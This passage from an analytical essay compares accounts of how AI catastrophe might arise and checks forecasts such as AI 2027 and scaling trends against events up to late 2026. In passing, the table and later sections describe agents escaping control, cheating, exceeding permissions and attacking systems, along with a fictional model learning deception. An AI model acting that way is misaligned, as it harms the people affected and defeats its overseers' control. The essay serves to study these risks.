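A small group with a new algorithm could avoid all four measures, because it would have no large training run and no obligation to let anyone test its system. Measuring the dangers from society's use of AI requires different statistics, such as labour's share of income or the number of hospitals and power companies that rely on the same model.

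## What does each account predict, and how have the predictions fared?

The six accounts of where catastrophe would come from imply different predictions, so events can provide some evidence about which are right. The table lists what someone who accepts each account should expect. Most entries are inferences, because few people have written down predictions in this form. The column on small models covers whether researchers could see the danger by studying models that are cheap to train.

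| Account | Who reaches dangerous capability first | Warning | First serious incidents | Do small models show the danger? | Effect of a halt to compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Companies with the largest training runs | Several generations of gradually stronger models | A leading model causes harm or helps an attacker | Mostly not | Slows the danger greatly |
| AI that improves AI | A leading company, probably in secret | Months, mostly visible only inside the company | Unreleased research agents escape control | No | Slows progress but may not stop it |
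| A new kind of algorithm | Possibly a small group | Two years at most, and perhaps none | Possibly none before the catastrophe | Yes, once somebody has the algorithm | Doesn't prevent the discovery |
| Flawed training | Any company that trains strong agents badly | Years of milder misbehaviour | Agents cheat, exceed their permissions and break into systems | Yes, in a weaker form | Buys time but repairs nothing |
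| Small or copied models | A large developer, then attackers | Months between the original and the copy | A small group carries out a cyberattack or a biological attack | Yes, because they are the danger | Delays new abilities but leaves existing copies |
| Society's use of AI | Nobody in particular | Years, though people may ignore it | Services that share a model fail together | Only when many of them interact | Little at first, since organisations keep adopting existing models |

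### Where the accounts give opposite answers

The accounts disagree most about what would happen if governments froze the world's stock of AI chips. On the scaling account, progress would slow a lot, and people would have much longer to prepare. If AI that improves AI is the main danger, progress could continue on the existing chips and might even accelerate. Christiano's advice makes most sense on the second view. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms, which a chip freeze alone wouldn't stop, until their security and alignment are ready.

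Even without a treaty, a slowdown in the growth of training compute could partly test the scaling account. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected such a slowdown in the coming years. If capability keeps rising as fast as before despite the slowdown, the scaling account will look much weaker.

The accounts also imply different reactions when a developer tries a new training method on a small model and finds nothing wrong. Somebody worried about flawed training should be slightly reassured, because bad training has produced broad misbehaviour in fairly small models. But the result should hardly reassure somebody worried about scaling, since the small model may be too weak to do anything dangerous.

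Byrnes's account of a new algorithm predicts so few visible signs that years without an alarming discovery can't count for much against it.

### How far one observation should change anyone's mind

Suppose someone is sure that exactly one of two accounts, A and B, is true, and gives each a 50% chance. Then something happens that had a probability of 0.2 if A is true and 0.6 if B is true. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of A is

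(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%

B therefore rises to 75%. Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters, so an event with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.06 would have had the same effect.

Most real evidence is weaker than this, because several accounts predict the same events. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the view that flawed training is the main danger, but people who worry about scaling also expected stronger models to do harmful things that nobody intended. If the probability of such an attack were 0.5 under A and 0.6 under B, the probability of A would fall only from 50% to about 45%.

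The accounts can also both be true, so evidence for one need not count against the other. Suppose A and B are independent, each has a 50% chance of being true, and the event has a 60% chance of happening if B is true and a 20% chance if it isn't, whether or not A is true. If the event happens, the probability of B still rises to 75%, but the probability of A stays at 50%.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of an AI catastrophe, combines at least four of the accounts. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds enormous data centres and uses its models to speed up AI research. China steals one of the models, and a later model gets better at deceiving people because deception earns reward in training. If half of this came true, it would still be unclear which account the outcome supported.

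### Did a small group get there first?

Yudkowsky's old scenario, in which a small team builds the first powerful AI without anyone else expecting it, has matched events poorly. The most capable models of 2026 came from companies that spend billions of dollars on chips, and there was plenty of warning.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that about twenty years ago many computer scientists found it wildly implausible that a catastrophic AI would come from a hacker's basement. They expected warning signs first, such as AI agents escaping containment and working together to hack websites, or AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The attack on Hugging Face and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis closely match these signs. Aaronson was writing from memory after some of the events had happened,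 so his account is weaker evidence than a forecast from the time. He also complains that people who once said such signs would alarm them now ask for new ones.

This record is strong evidence against the idea that a small group would build the *first* powerful AI. It hardly weakens Byrnes's view, since he guessed in 2025 that the new paradigm was 5 to 25 years away and so would not have expected it by 2026.

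### Did scaling hit a wall?

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His description fit OpenAI's pretraining for more than a year, until the loss on the company's code began to fall much faster in February 2026.

Many people took such claims to mean that overall AI progress was about to slow down, but the best capability scores were already rising about twice as fast as they had before reasoning models.

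Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats OpenAI's figures as confirming his argument from the year before that pretraining was still working but had become boring next to reinforcement learning. The figures support him better for 2026 than for 2025. He would also like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help show whether larger runs had stopped helping or OpenAI had stopped making them. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that no leading company had completed a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, a model released in February 2025. If they were right, nobody had really tested whether larger runs would still help.

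### Forecasts of steady progress

People who expected AI to keep improving at a regular pace made better forecasts than those who expected it to stall, but most still underestimated how fast it would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. In March 2025 Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra inference compute, and better software for letting models act as agents would all keep producing progress through 2028, and so far all four have.

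His numerical forecasts were less accurate. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Researchers' forecasts about open problems in mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, was proved less than two years after the survey.

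Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read small gains in test scores as small progress. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, so if progress is steady on that scale, a test that looks hopeless can be nearly solved a couple of years later.

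Some people had expected a sudden leap instead. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Redwood Research analyst Greenblatt (2025) describes what very fast progress might have looked like. With larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning, models might by August 2025 have completed half of the software tasks that take a human eight hours. That didn't happen. METR's time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, or roughly 3.3-fold growth a year. In 2025 it doubled about every 135 days, or 6.5-fold growth a year. Progress sped up, but several training runs much larger than GPT-4's produced no very large jump.

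The scaling account predicts that developers will get to study several increasingly strong models before a dangerous one, and the absence of large jumps fits that prediction. It is harder to explain on this account why progress was faster than forecast, because much of the extra speed came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Cotra's 2020 forecast had a similar weakness.

### The predictions in *AI 2027*

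*AI 2027* is easier to check than most scenarios because it gives many numbers and dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A co-author compares it to an 80th-percentile fast scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Somewhat slower progress than the scenario describes would therefore roughly match their expectations and shouldn't count against their forecast.

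Overall, progress has been slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that the measures they could quantify were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a range of 70% to 90%. At 75%, the world in December 2026, 20 months after the scenario's publication, would be about where the scenario put it after 15 months, in July 2026.

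Individual predictions varied widely around this average, though. The scenario predicted that OpenBrain's best public model would take 10^27 FLOP to train in late 2025. The highest estimate for a real model was still slightly below that in September 2026, although companies may have done larger training runs in secret. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. Revenue was well above the prediction. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

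AI's contribution to AI research went from behind the scenario's schedule to ahead of it within nine months. The scenario predicted that AI would make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, and in February its authors judged that the actual speedup was behind that prediction. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

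If compute arrives later than forecast and AI helps with research earlier than forecast, the account based on AI that improves AI becomes more credible relative to the scaling account. How much more depends on whether METR is right that AI, rather than late reinforcement learning at Anthropic, was the main cause of the speed-up. A forecast that gave the speed-up a 4% chance should lose a lot of credibility if the speed-up happened, but METR only estimated one from limited evidence.

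The scenario also failed to predict how crude the first incidents would be. Its fictional company sees mostly flattery and small lies in 2025. In January 2027, its safety team finds that a model might be able to survive outside the company, but doesn't know whether it would want to. Real agents had attacked another company six months before that date. This modestly supports the flawed-training account, because the models' bad habits were visible before the models were capable enough to hide them well.

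The political predictions have done worst. The scenario has China beginning to merge its AI companies in mid-2026, but Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other. Nardo finds the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents and that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but he wrongly expected a great surge in AI propaganda, AI persuasion that shifted people's politics, and an internet divided into ideological camps.

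Those misses count slightly against accounts in which AI ruins public debate, such as Kasirzadeh's, although her scenario is set in 2040. The labour market hasn't provided a better test so far. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment by now, and people who worry about gradual disempowerment needn't have expected one either.

### What forecasters expect in 2027

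Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029. They ended their discussion in November 2026 with predictions for the following year. According to Patel's summary, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, and AI that can control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

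Erdil's predictions are more ambitious than they sound. In *AI 2027*, the leading model of early 2026 is still bad at video games it hasn't played before. An AI that could beat any such game would have to handle many unfamiliar rules. If its developers hadn't trained it on those games, its success would be some evidence against Byrnes's view that language models struggle to build on what they discover.

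Kokotajlo's colleagues have moved closer to his view. Lifland and colleagues all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

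They used several methods to make the first forecast, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic. If its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or METR misjudged the cause of the acceleration, several of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

The group's forecasts have also changed quickly. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that automates coding was late 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved it to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. By August, his median was November 2027. It is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but a shift of two years in eight months means the original date was not very secure.

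At the end of 2027, the prediction most worth checking will be that companies have fully automated AI research. Kokotajlo thinks this is slightly more likely than not, so suppose his view gives it a 55% chance and a sceptic's view gives it 10%. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely to be right would put Kokotajlo's at about 85% if it happened and 33% if it didn't, so full automation would be stronger evidence for his view than its absence would be against it. Full automation still wouldn't show that AI can improve itself without more chips, unless compute had stopped growing in the meantime. If it didn't happen but companies or governments had deliberately slowed AI research during the year, that would be very weak evidence against Kokotajlo's view, because his forecast assumes that they don't.
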